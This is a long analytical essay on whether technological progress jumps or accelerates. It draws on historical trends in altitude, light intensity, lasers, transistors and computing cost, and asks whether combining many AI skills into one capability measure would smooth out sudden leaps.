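Grace would intuitively expect narrower measures to be jumpier, because leaps in narrow trends would average out in broader ones. For example, the top speed of Volkswagens would be jumpier than that of all cars, which would be jumpier than that of all transport, and so on up to all man-made objects. But Grace is not sure this makes sense and leaves the question open.

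One difficulty is that a record is a maximum rather than an average. Suppose rockets and aircraft both reach greater heights every year, and rockets start lower but improve faster. The overall altitude record follows aircraft until rockets overtake them, then follows rockets, so its graph has a corner. This is an acceleration rather than a jump, because the two are level when rockets overtake aircraft. But if the new trend is steep and records are infrequent, the next record can easily be ten years ahead of the old trend.

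Something similar seems to have happened in 1957, when pellets launched into space broke the altitude record. AI Impacts scores them as 35 years early. According to Grace, they would have been less surprising to someone extrapolating from the narrower trend in liquid-fuel rockets alone.

Some narrower records were also smoother. Missiles do not carry passengers, so the record for the fastest passenger crossing of the Atlantic has no leap in 1957. Its later discontinuities, Concorde in 1973 and the SR-71 spy plane in 1974, came only 19 and 21 years early. The altitude record for any man-made object has had four discontinuities since 1900, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds just one in the record for people, when Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961, 23 years early. Narrowing a record can therefore create leaps or prevent them. Planes could not cross an ocean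 until they were far faster than ships, so requiring a crossing produced a leap. Requiring a person on board prevented some leaps by excluding guns and pellets.

Grace also asks whether trends become smoother as they depend on more parts. If so, the energy density of fuel should be jumpier than the power of engines, and engine power jumpier than the speed of cars. Grace finds this intuitive but notes that the eight trends related to basic physics were not especially jumpy. For example, the energy of particle accelerators had no discontinuities.

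Surprises in basic science do not reliably cause leaps either, though they caused two of the largest, nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductor of 1987. The superconductor worked above 90 kelvin, when physicists had understood the standard theory to rule out anything much above 30. By Grace's quick count, the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances of similar importance, but probably far fewer immediately gave people a new capability.

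### Why measures of value might be smoother

There is an economic reason to expect smooth progress in whatever people care about most. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) imagines a range of possible projects that all get a little cheaper every year. If a project is a great bargain this year, it was a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. People therefore start each project when it is only just worth doing.

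Suppose a canal would be worth £100 million. Last year it would have cost £103 million, so nobody built it. This year the cost has fallen to £98 million, and a company builds it for a gain of £2 million. The canal might be three times as long as any before it, so the record for length jumps, but the return on investment is ordinary. On this model, a new technology can suddenly be very good only if it is also very expensive.

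The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If flying the Atlantic is valuable, people will try it as soon as a plane can barely manage it. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first crossing, and several teams were competing for it by 1919. The winners were two airmen in a converted bomber, which clearly could not replace an ocean liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped, but air travel probably did not become much more valuable to ordinary passengers.

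Progress is also smoother on measures people care about, because they search harder for improvements and can usually find plenty of small ones. Between 1841 and 1909, Atlantic liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. The record rose in many small steps, with only one discontinuity, equal to ten years of progress. In the later era of flight, the record seems to have mattered less, and discontinuities were more frequent. The fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, was made in a plane from 1965, apparently without much planning. AI Impacts regards the comparison as weak support for the idea that neglected measures jump more. It is weak partly because the Blue Riband data are unusually complete, and complete data tend to look smoother.

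Grace argues that the economic model does not explain nuclear weapons, although they seem to fit it because they were suddenly very powerful and also very expensive. The model assumes that people know about a project and wait until it is worth the cost. But a few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally did not think they were possible, so nobody had been waiting. As soon as governments took the idea seriously, it seemed to merit a significant fraction of national income. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* likewise suggests that people discovered nuclear weapons only after they were already worth building. It was therefore partly luck that they were no cheaper than TNT per unit of energy.

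This limits what the argument can show about AI. The huge effort going into AI makes it less likely that developers have overlooked a cheap improvement they already know how to make, but it does much less to reduce the chance of a jump from a method nobody has thought of.

Explosive energy per dollar may also have been the wrong measure of value. One plane can carry a nuclear bomb, but the equivalent in conventional bombs takes a great many planes, and Grace notes that the planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs. So the full cost of delivering an attack might have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. Grace still guesses that progress generally gets smoother as measures get closer to what people care about, but nuclear weapons, the most closely studied case, may be an exception.

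Penicillin shows how hard this is to check. The researchers looked at its effect on syphilis and found no discontinuity in American cases or deaths. It also seems not to have been much more effective than the previous drug, based on a tentative reading of the medical literature. Its main advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take, but Grace found no ready figures for that. A rough qualitative comparison shows no clear leap, because treatment was already improving very quickly. Not long before, the usual treatment had been mercury, and a newer one was to infect the patient with malaria.

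## How did the transistor and the laser reach many different measures?

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor in 1947. A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor that amplifies or switches an electric current, as vacuum tubes had done before. Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in 1960. A laser's light waves are in step, so the beam stays narrow and a lens can focus it onto a tiny spot.

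The transistor and the laser are both enabling technologies, meaning components or methods that improve many other products. This makes them better precedents for AI than an oversized ship or an inaccurate gun. Each affected many measures, but the effects were spread over a decade or more. The few measures with long records show accelerations or no clear change, rather than jumps.

### Brighter light before and after the laser

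The intensity of light is the power it delivers to each square centimetre. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* estimates that the intensity of the brightest known source rose by about 0.4% a year between 424 BC, when people were lighting fires with lenses, and 1943. Then physicists on the Manhattan Project needed very short, bright flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded high explosive with argon gas, and the shock wave heated the argon to about 25,000 kelvin. Earlier lamps and flashes had reached 4,000 or 5,000. The power that a hot body radiates from each square centimetre rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a body five times as hot is 5⁴, or 625, times as intense. AI Impacts estimates that the argon flash came about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

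Light sources that work by being hot have hardly improved since. AI Impacts found that the laser caused no discontinuity in 1960, but that progress afterwards was extremely fast because engineers could make a laser's light more intense without making anything hotter. The best lasers are now about 10¹⁶ times as intense as the argon flash.

The exact rates are uncertain. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) gives an average doubling time of about ten years between 1800 and 1945, and six months for more than 15 years after the laser. AI Impacts puts the later figure at four months. Over 15 years, doubling every six months gives a billionfold improvement, while doubling every four months gives an improvement of about 35 trillion times. AI Impacts also reports average growth of 190% a year from 1943 to 2008, which is hard to reconcile with its own factor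 of 10¹⁶, because that factor works out at about 76% a year over those 65 years. On any of these figures, progress became much faster.

The finding that the laser caused no discontinuity is much less certain than the finding that progress accelerated. It depends on the trend the researchers assumed for 1960. They measured from an arc lamp of 1936 and treated the argon flash of 1943 as part of a new, much steeper trend. Almost no advance would look early against a trend that steep. But the argon flash was a dead end, so it is doubtful that anyone in 1959 should have expected hot light sources to keep improving at that rate. AI Impacts also contradicts itself, writing at one point that the flash and the laser "both caused large jumps".

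Few people were waiting for the laser. Albert Einstein had described the basic mechanism in 1917, and Charles Townes, who helped invent the laser, thought that somebody could have built one by 1930. A leading physics journal rejected Maiman's report. Lawyers at Bell Labs were at first unwilling to apply for a patent because they saw no relevance to telephones. According to Korzekwa, the spot the device produced was too dim to photograph for publication.

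### One laser, many starting dates

Eye surgeons were among the first to use the laser, within 18 months of its invention. They could move quickly because they had been treating the retina with intense light from lamps for years, so they already had a procedure and needed only a better light source.

Laser rangefinders followed a few years later. A rangefinder times how long a pulse takes to reach a target and return:

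distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A timing error of about seven billionths of a second makes the measured distance wrong by one metre. Rangefinders therefore needed lasers that gave very short pulses, which physicists developed in the early 1960s, and electronics fast enough to time them. The same method can measure the distance to the Moon, but precise measurements also required a good reflector there. Apollo 11's astronauts left one in 1969.

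In 1967 British engineers cut sheet steel with a jet of oxygen and a carbon dioxide laser, a type first built in 1964. American supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974, once grocers had agreed on a common code and small computers could look up the prices. The compact disc went on sale in 1982. It required lasers cheap enough for a household appliance and chips that could turn digits back into music.

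Telecommunications is the best-documented case. A laser beam can carry an enormous amount of information, but fog and rain block it, so telephone companies needed something to send it through. The glass fibres of the early 1960s absorbed nearly all the light within a short distance. Engineers calculated that a useful fibre had to transmit at least 1% of the light over a kilometre, and Corning, an American glass company, managed this in 1970. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* uses this case to illustrate the economist Nathan Rosenberg's point that an invention's success may depend on complementary inventions. The laser had to change as well. Maiman's used a ruby rod and a flash lamp, while the first commercial fibre systems used tiny lasers made of the semiconductor gallium arsenide.

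When fibre did arrive, it was only slightly better than what it replaced. AI Impacts gives the bandwidth of the best coaxial (copper) system of 1975 and of the first commercial fibre system, along with the distance a signal could travel before equipment had to boost it:

- **Coaxial cable:** 274 megabits per second × 1 kilometre = 274
- **Optical fibre:** 45 megabits per second × 10 kilometres = 450

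The fibre carried less than a fifth as much information per second but carried it ten times as far, for an overall advantage of about 1.6 times. Telecommunications had been improving by about 11% a year, so this was roughly five years of progress, too little to count as a discontinuity. Fibre's 27-year score on an exponential trend comes from a graph that has only a few points for each technology and leaves out the best coaxial cables and the worst fibres.

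Korzekwa estimates that performance doubled every six years before fibre and every two years after it, but is unsure how to interpret the change, because the steeper curve that AI Impacts preferred also fits the whole period. If that curve is right, fibre may only have continued an acceleration that was already under way.

Improvements to an existing technology can also delay the arrival of a new one. Rosenberg, quoted by the Stanford University News Service, observed that engineers kept finding ways to send more messages through each old transmission system, often with only minor changes, which frequently postponed the next one. Such improvements probably also make jumps smaller. If coaxial cable had stopped improving in 1960, fibre would have been much further ahead of it in the late 1970s.

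### The transistor in hearing aids, radios, exchanges and computers

Hearing aids with transistors went on sale at the end of 1952. Manufacturers already made hearing aids with valves, and customers would pay a good deal for one that was smaller and used less battery power. The first transistor radio for the general public followed in 1954, once manufacturers could make transistors that amplified signals at radio frequencies.

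*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) dates the transistor's introduction in computers to between 1953 and 1956. Telephone exchanges took longer. The National Academies date AT&T's first electronic switching service to the late 1950s, and its memory still used cathode-ray tubes, a kind of valve. AT&T did not open its first full-scale commercial electronic exchange until 1965.

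This order arose partly because large machines need much more reliable components. Suppose each transistor has a 99.99% chance of lasting the week. A hearing aid with three transistors will almost certainly work all week, but a computer with 10,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through the week without a failure, because 0.9999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.37. Transistors can therefore be reliable enough for one product years before they are reliable enough for another.

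### Computing got cheaper at much the same rate

If the transistor caused a jump anywhere, the cost of computing would be a natural place to look. Nordhaus collected data on about 250 devices, from pencil and paper to the machines of 2006. The unit of performance is a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For later machines, Nordhaus linked together a series of more demanding tests. The study then estimates how fast the cost of a unit of computing fell in each period, after inflation. The rates are easier to compare as the time the cost took to halve:

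| Period | Main hardware | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | People, mechanical calculators, relays | No clear decline |
| 1945–1955 | Valves | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | Valves, then transistors | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, then early microprocessors | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 3 years 2 months |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 14 months |

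The great acceleration came around 1944, before the transistor existed. The rate of progress hardly changed when transistors replaced valves. The other clear acceleration came around 1985, well into the era of the microprocessor (a whole processor on one chip), and no new kind of component explains it.

These estimates are less precise than they look. The margin of error on the change in 1955 is so wide that the true halving time over the next decade could have been anything from about 13 months to more than three years. The transistor may have affected the rate, but any effect was too small to detect in Nordhaus's data.

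The method also cannot detect jumps, because Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope can change at certain dates but which cannot break. A sudden drop in cost would appear as a steeper slope or as noise. A cruder check is to compare the median cost of computing in each decade. It fell about 34-fold from the 1940s to the 1950s, 23-fold from the 1950s to the 1960s, and 57-fold from the 1960s to the 1970s. (Nordhaus's table prints a figure for the 1950s that is a hundred times too high, so these ratios use the one implied by the growth rates published alongside it.) If there was a jump when transistors arrived, it was too small to stand out from ordinary progress.

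Valves may have caused something closer to a jump, but in speed rather than cost. The median device of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as that of 1900 to 1939, but the new machines were also very expensive, so the cost per unit of computing fell by a factor of less than four. Data from before 1945 are poor, however, and Nordhaus warns of large errors.

The engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee assembled records of the best performance in storing, transmitting and processing information, mostly going back to the nineteenth century. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed six of these series and found that doubling times shrank in all of them. A steadily steepening curve fits the data about as well as two exponentials joined at a sharp bend. They therefore decline to treat the bends as technological revolutions, and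 they say this is where they differ from Nordhaus. But they too considered only unbroken curves, so their analysis is evidence about acceleration, not jumps.

The dispute is about what happened in the 1940s, and the transistor isn't special under either reading. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, points out that what computers could do had already been improving for about 50 years, and that Moore's prediction extended this trend. The trend has since continued through several further changes in hardware. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, although more slowly since the mid-2010s.

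The transistor's largest effects may have been on size, portability and reliability rather than on cost or speed. Nordhaus's measures leave out these qualities, which made transistors attractive in hearing aids. A record of the smallest working radio might well contain a jump in 1954, but AI Impacts did not study such a record.

### Why one invention looks like many events

The table below puts the two histories together. "Unscored" means that neither AI Impacts nor Nordhaus measured the trend.

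| Measure or use | First affected | Jump or acceleration | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laser (1960)** | | | |
| Light intensity | 1960 | Acceleration | Nothing further |
| Eye surgery | 1961 | Unscored | Little, since surgeons already used bright lamps |
| Rangefinding | Mid-1960s | Unscored | Very short pulses and fast timing circuits |
| Cutting steel | 1967 | Unscored | The carbon dioxide laser |
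| Distance to the Moon | 1969 | Unscored | A reflector on the Moon |
| Barcode scanning in shops | 1974 | Unscored | A common code and small computers |
| Telecommunications | Late 1970s | Small step, then probably acceleration | Low-loss fibre and semiconductor lasers |
| Recorded music | 1982 | Unscored | Cheap semiconductor lasers and decoding chips |
| **Transistor (1947)** | | | |
| Hearing aids | 1952 | Unscored | Little, since valve models already existed |
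| Computing cost | Mid-1950s | Neither detected | Fast transistors, reliable in their thousands |
| Pocket radios | 1954 | Unscored | Transistors that worked at radio frequencies |
| Telephone switching | About 1960 | Unscored | Reliable electronic memory and control |

Each use has several requirements, and it becomes practical only when the last of them is in place:

date of first use = the latest date on which any requirement is met

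The laser was the last thing eye surgeons needed, so they could start using it almost at once. Long-distance telephone calls also needed optical fibre, which came ten years after the laser, so 1960 was not an important date for that measure. Planes entered the record for crossing the Atlantic in much the same way, in 1919, when they finally had the range. An enabling technology has many uses, and it affects the measure for each one only when the other requirements for that use are met. Somebody who looked only at the measures would see unrelated improvements in medicine, surveying, retail and music, with no sign that they had a common source.

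The long gaps could also produce jumps, as the wait for enough range did with planes. Fibre did not produce a jump, because telephone companies were looking for a better cable and adopted fibre when it was barely better. Most of the uses in the table have no scored trend, so it is unclear how often each case occurs.

The laser counts as one invention partly because a single name covers several devices. The ruby laser of 1960, the carbon dioxide laser that cut steel and the semiconductor laser in a compact disc player work on the same principle, but engineers had to invent each of them. Some of the delay was therefore time spent making further inventions, rather than the time one finished invention took to spread.

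Korzekwa finds similar delays in many other major advances. First versions are usually so bad that they have little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. This happens because an inventor who only wants to make a thing work can ignore everything that would make it useful. Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his competitors were attempting more practical designs, which were harder to get right. After the first version, the technology improves rapidly because so many easy improvements remain.

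Korzekwa offers these patterns as impressions rather than statistical results, and puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50%. The technologies are not a random sample, because most were originally candidates for the list of discontinuities. There are also exceptions. Computer hardware does not fit the pattern of faster progress after a major advance, and nuclear weapons do not fit the pattern of poor first versions. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything.

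### An AI model needs no new hardware for each use

If AI follows these patterns, Korzekwa expects new abilities to appear first in rather poor systems and then to improve very quickly. But a general AI model is easier to apply to new uses than the laser was. Engineers spent decades redesigning lasers for uses such as compact disc players, whereas the user of an AI model only has to type a different request. When a developer releases a better model, everyone with access can try it on every task that same day, except for tasks that need a robot or some other special equipment.

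This removes one cause of delay, but a model may still become good enough for different uses at different times, as the transistor did. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes. It will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. If the next model makes a tenth as many errors, it will complete the hundred-step task about 90% of the time, but a thousand-step task only about 37% of the time. People also tolerate more errors in some uses than in others. A one-in-ten chance of an error may be acceptable in a first draft of an advertisement, but not in a drug prescription.

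So a new model is unlikely to become useful for everything at once, even though people can try it on everything at once. It could still become useful for many things on the same day, which the laser never did. How many depends on how much better each model is than the last and how much the requirements of different uses vary. If developers release small improvements every few months, new uses should arrive steadily, a few at a time, but a model far better than its predecessor could bring together uses that would otherwise have arrived years apart.

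## Does combining many skills into one measure smooth out the jumps?

Combining many skills into one measure smooths out the jumps a great deal if the skills improve independently, but hardly at all if they improve at the same time.

Suppose an AI system has N skills. Each skill gains something every year, and the gains vary around their usual level with variance s², so their typical spread is s. The correlation between any two skills' gains is r, which is 0 if the gains are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. Then:

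variance of the average gain = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

Adding more skills shrinks the second term in the brackets but leaves the first unchanged. The table gives the square root of the expression in brackets, which is the spread of the average as a fraction of s.

| Correlation between gains (r) | 10 skills | 100 skills | Unlimited skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
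| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Averaging a hundred independent skills cuts the spread to a tenth of a single skill's. If the skills correlate at 0.5, the spread falls only to about 0.7 of a single skill's, and adding thousands more skills would barely help. A hundred such skills smooth the average about as well as two independent ones would.

Averaging also shrinks jumps that affect only some of the skills. If one skill in a hundred leaps ten years ahead of its trend, the average moves ahead by 0.1 years, which nobody would notice. If a single advance lifts sixty of the skills by ten years each, the average moves ahead by six years, which is still too little to count as a discontinuity. To put the average ten years ahead, an advance would have to lift all hundred skills by ten years, or fifty of them by twenty.

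Very rare, very large leaps are an exception. Nuclear weapons came around 7,000 years early, and if one skill in a hundred leapt that far, it alone would move the average by 70 years. This could not happen on a score that limits how much each skill can add, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, which allows ten points for each ability.

### Records, averages and weakest links

An average is only one way to combine skills. Suppose a system scores 20, 75, 80, 85 and 90 on five skills, and compare what two different leaps do to its weakest score, its average and its best score:

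| | Weakest | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| If the skill at 20 leaps to 95 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| If the skill at 80 leaps to 100 | 20 | 74 | 100 |

A record is a maximum, so a single contender can make it jump by far outperforming the others, as planes did with the record for crossing the Atlantic.

Whether a system can replace a whole worker depends on the minimum, because a system that can't do one essential part of a job can't do the whole job. Leaps in skills other than the weakest don't change the minimum. When the weakest skill leaps, the minimum rises only as far as the next weakest skill's score, 75 in the example. So the minimum can jump a long way only if one skill has fallen far behind the others and then suddenly catches up.

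An average jumps if many of its parts leap together, or if one part that counts for a lot does. The economist Xavier Gabaix showed in 2011 why unequal weights matter. In an economy with a few enormous firms, shocks to individual firms do not cancel out in the national total, even if there are a great many small firms as well. For independent skills:

spread of a weighted average = s × √(sum of the squared weights)

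With a hundred equal weights, this is 0.1 × s. If one skill has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest, it is 0.5 × s, and a ten-year leap in the heavily weighted skill moves the average by five years. A measure that weighted AI's skills by use might be this lopsided, because people use AI far more for some things, such as programming, than for others.

General capability is closest to an average of many skills. But a graph of the most capable AI over time plots whichever model has the highest average at each date. The graph could jump if one developer's model suddenly improved at every skill, even if every rival's model improved steadily.

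### Models that do well on one test usually do well on others

The evidence on r comes mainly from studies of language models. Researchers compare many models' scores on many tests to see whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the rest. If they do, a single underlying quantity, called a common factor, may account for most of the differences between models.

One way to find out is to calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of N tests has the same correlation r, the share of the variation it captures is r + (1 − r) ÷ N. This is the same expression as in the averaging formula, so we can use the share to work out how much averaging smooths the scores. If the share is 80%, the average of the tests has √0.8, or about 0.9, times the spread of a single test.

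An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. The researchers interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Together, the three explained 82% of the variation, and their correlations with one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models.

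Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), used a much larger sample and found a strong general factor. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues used the main components of models' scores to predict how the models would do on other tasks, including tasks that require a model to act as an agent. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, all found one dominant factor:

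| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation that one factor captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ. Some of Zhu's 96 "models" are the same model with different settings for how long it reasons. Counting each model once made the general factor more dominant, so these near-duplicates don't explain the result.

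In people, the first component usually captures 40–60% of the variation in a set of mental tests, so the factor in AI looks stronger than the one psychologists call general intelligence. If AI's yearly gains were as closely related as these scores, averaging would reduce the spread by only 5% to 19%.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a lower share of about half, which would reduce the spread by around 30%. Epoch AI used only tests created since 2023 and had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

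### Why the scores may overstate r

These studies measure how scores in different skills correlate across models, but r in the averaging formula is the correlation between the skills' yearly gains, which can be very different. Suppose a developer releases one model a year for five years. The models' scores in maths and coding both rise by ten points a year, apart from unrelated deviations of about five points in each. The two scores will correlate at about 0.9 because later models are better at both. But an unusually large gain in maths doesn't make an unusually large gain in coding any more likely, so r is zero.

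Psychologists avoid most of this problem by testing people of similar ages. If they tested everyone from toddlers to graduates together, nearly all mental abilities would seem to be one ability. AI researchers often compare models that differ this widely. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between different tests' rankings of models, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

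Several researchers have tried to correct for this:

- Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each test. The common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between what remained was 0.71.
- Zhu adjusted for release date and found that the main factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on this drop runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the adjustment might have made no difference.
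- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, corrected for the size of models rather than their date, and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, this correction lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

Averaging a hundred skills would leave 84% of the spread if r were 0.71, and 70% if r were 0.48. So even the corrected figures imply only modest smoothing.

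Correcting for date is clearly right, because a jump is a departure from the trend. Correcting for size is more debatable, because size is a shared cause of many skills, and shared causes could make general capability jump. If a developer suddenly trained a model a hundred times larger than any before it, most of the model's skills would probably improve at once. Kearns's result suggests that much of the common factor comes from size, which developers have to pay for, so a jump caused by size would require a jump in spending or in computing power.

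None of these corrections quite gives r. A developer that is richer or more skilled than the others can have models above trend on every test for years, which raises the correlation between scores without any sudden gain. A better estimate would come from following each developer's best model from one release to the next and correlating the unexpected part of the gains across tests.

The models aren't independent of one another either. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of which were modified copies or mixtures of a small number of original models. Treating these models as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases the results towards whatever pattern holds in the largest families of related models. The original models also have a lot in common, since developers train them on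 overlapping text from the internet, use similar designs and try to improve on the same well-known tests.

If similar methods explain the correlation, it could weaken as methods diverge. Krakauer sees signs of this in models that work through a problem at length before answering. On four tests, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a decline. When all the models were pooled, the common factor accounted for 93% of the variation on the same tests.

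### Are the tests really measuring different skills?

The choice of tests matters at least as much as the choice of models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and grouped the tests by the capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, that their designers said they measured. Tests often correlated as strongly with tests from other groups as with tests from their own. Sometimes the format mattered more than the ability being tested, so two multiple-choice tests of different abilities correlated more strongly than two differently scored tests of the same ability. So an index of a hundred such tests might measure far fewer than a hundred skills.

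Safety tests, by contrast, often correlated only weakly with each other, even when they were supposed to measure the same aspect of safety. The common factor therefore applies to what models can do, but not to everything people measure about them.

The factor is also weaker on less familiar tests. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks adapted from psychological tests for people, and the first component captured 39% of the variation. Two working-memory tasks that correlate at 0.32 in people correlated at 0.08 in the models. The models' scores were very consistent across repeated measurements, so noise doesn't explain the difference. With a share of 39%, averaging across skills would leave about 63% of the spread.

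Another reason to suspect that popular tests agree with one another too well is that people design and choose tests that can distinguish the current leading models (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). A test on which all of them score zero isn't much use for comparing them, so it tends to drop out of the data, along with any skill that has lagged behind.

A high correlation also does not show why skills improve together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in either world, but a jump in the combined measure would be less likely in the contingent world, because a breakthrough in one skill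 would not improve the others.

### Uneven skills are compatible with a common factor

Current models are much better at some things than others. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. This unevenness doesn't prove that AI's skills improve separately, because they could all improve in lockstep from very different starting points. The model's profile would then stay uneven, and r would still be 1.

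Uneven gains are better evidence. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores for reasoning and mathematics rose a lot, but scores for speed and long-term memory didn't rise at all. This suggests that r is well below 1 for a broad enough set of skills. However, this is only one comparison between two models, and a score of zero can hide progress too small to register.

There are also signs that improving one skill can make another worse. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at plain text prediction. Hardy and colleagues found that as models get larger, they can improve on one test while getting worse on another.

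Epoch AI found a second, weaker component in its data, of borderline statistical significance. It named the component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. High-scoring models were good at operating computers and at long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. This was consistent with Anthropic's focus on coding and agents at the time. Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, since investment in one area had not made Claude exceptional in the others.

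Krakauer's evidence looks stronger, but the method makes negative correlations almost inevitable. After removing the common factor from the scores on five tests, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and suggests that general ability had been masking specialisation. All five tests contributed nearly equally to the factor, so removing it leaves five numbers that sum to roughly zero for each model. When one is high, the others must be lower on average. Five such numbers have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there is no specialisation.

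Scores in competition maths still correlated with scores in graduate-level science, and scores on simple arithmetic problems with scores on short programming tasks. So there are probably groups of related skills beneath the common factor, but they are small in comparison. When Zhu used a model's other scores to predict its results on tests of paid professional work and similar tasks, a single overall average explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with some statistical methods.

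### Many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

The skills discussed so far, such as maths and coding, are each made up of many smaller skills, so averaging may already smooth out jumps within each one. The usual measure of a language model's overall error is its loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss falls very smoothly as developers make models larger and train them on more text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this smooth curve is the sum of a huge number of sudden steps.

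Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. What a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers. The model either has a piece or doesn't.
2. Some pieces are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. Usefulness follows a power law. The kth piece helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

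Suppose each piece, once learned, reduces the error on the predictions it helps with from b to a. Adding up the errors from all the pieces that a model has not yet learned gives, approximately:

loss after learning n pieces = a + constant × n^−α

This curve is smooth, like those researchers observe. If α is 0.4, a model that has learned 1,000 pieces reduces its remaining avoidable error by only about 0.04% when it learns one more. Learning another 1,000 reduces it by 24%.

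Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem to check that this could happen. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one a small neural network had to work out whether three particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but they learned different subtasks at different points, and the overall loss fell smoothly.

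Real language models fit this explanation less well. The researchers examined models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some individual predictions improved abruptly at a particular size, but most improved at several sizes. That could mean that most predictions depend on many pieces, or that learning often isn't all-or-nothing, and the data don't show which.

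Other researchers have since found more direct evidence of sudden gains hidden in smooth curves. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra developed a method that separates the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples. The groups showed breakthroughs during training that weren't visible in the overall loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cautions that a sudden gain on a task doesn't prove the model acquired one new piece, since several partial gains could produce the same curve.

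The hypothesis predicts smooth overall progress only because it assumes that individual skills improve at different times. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives a small example of what can happen when they improve together. One version of the language model BERT seemed to get suddenly better at using surrounding words at every distance at once, and its overall loss dropped visibly. In another version, whose training the researchers had altered to suppress a grammatical structure, the same improvements came one after another, and the loss declined gradually. The timing is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had fewer snapshots of the first model around the time of its drop.

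### Were the sudden abilities an illusion?

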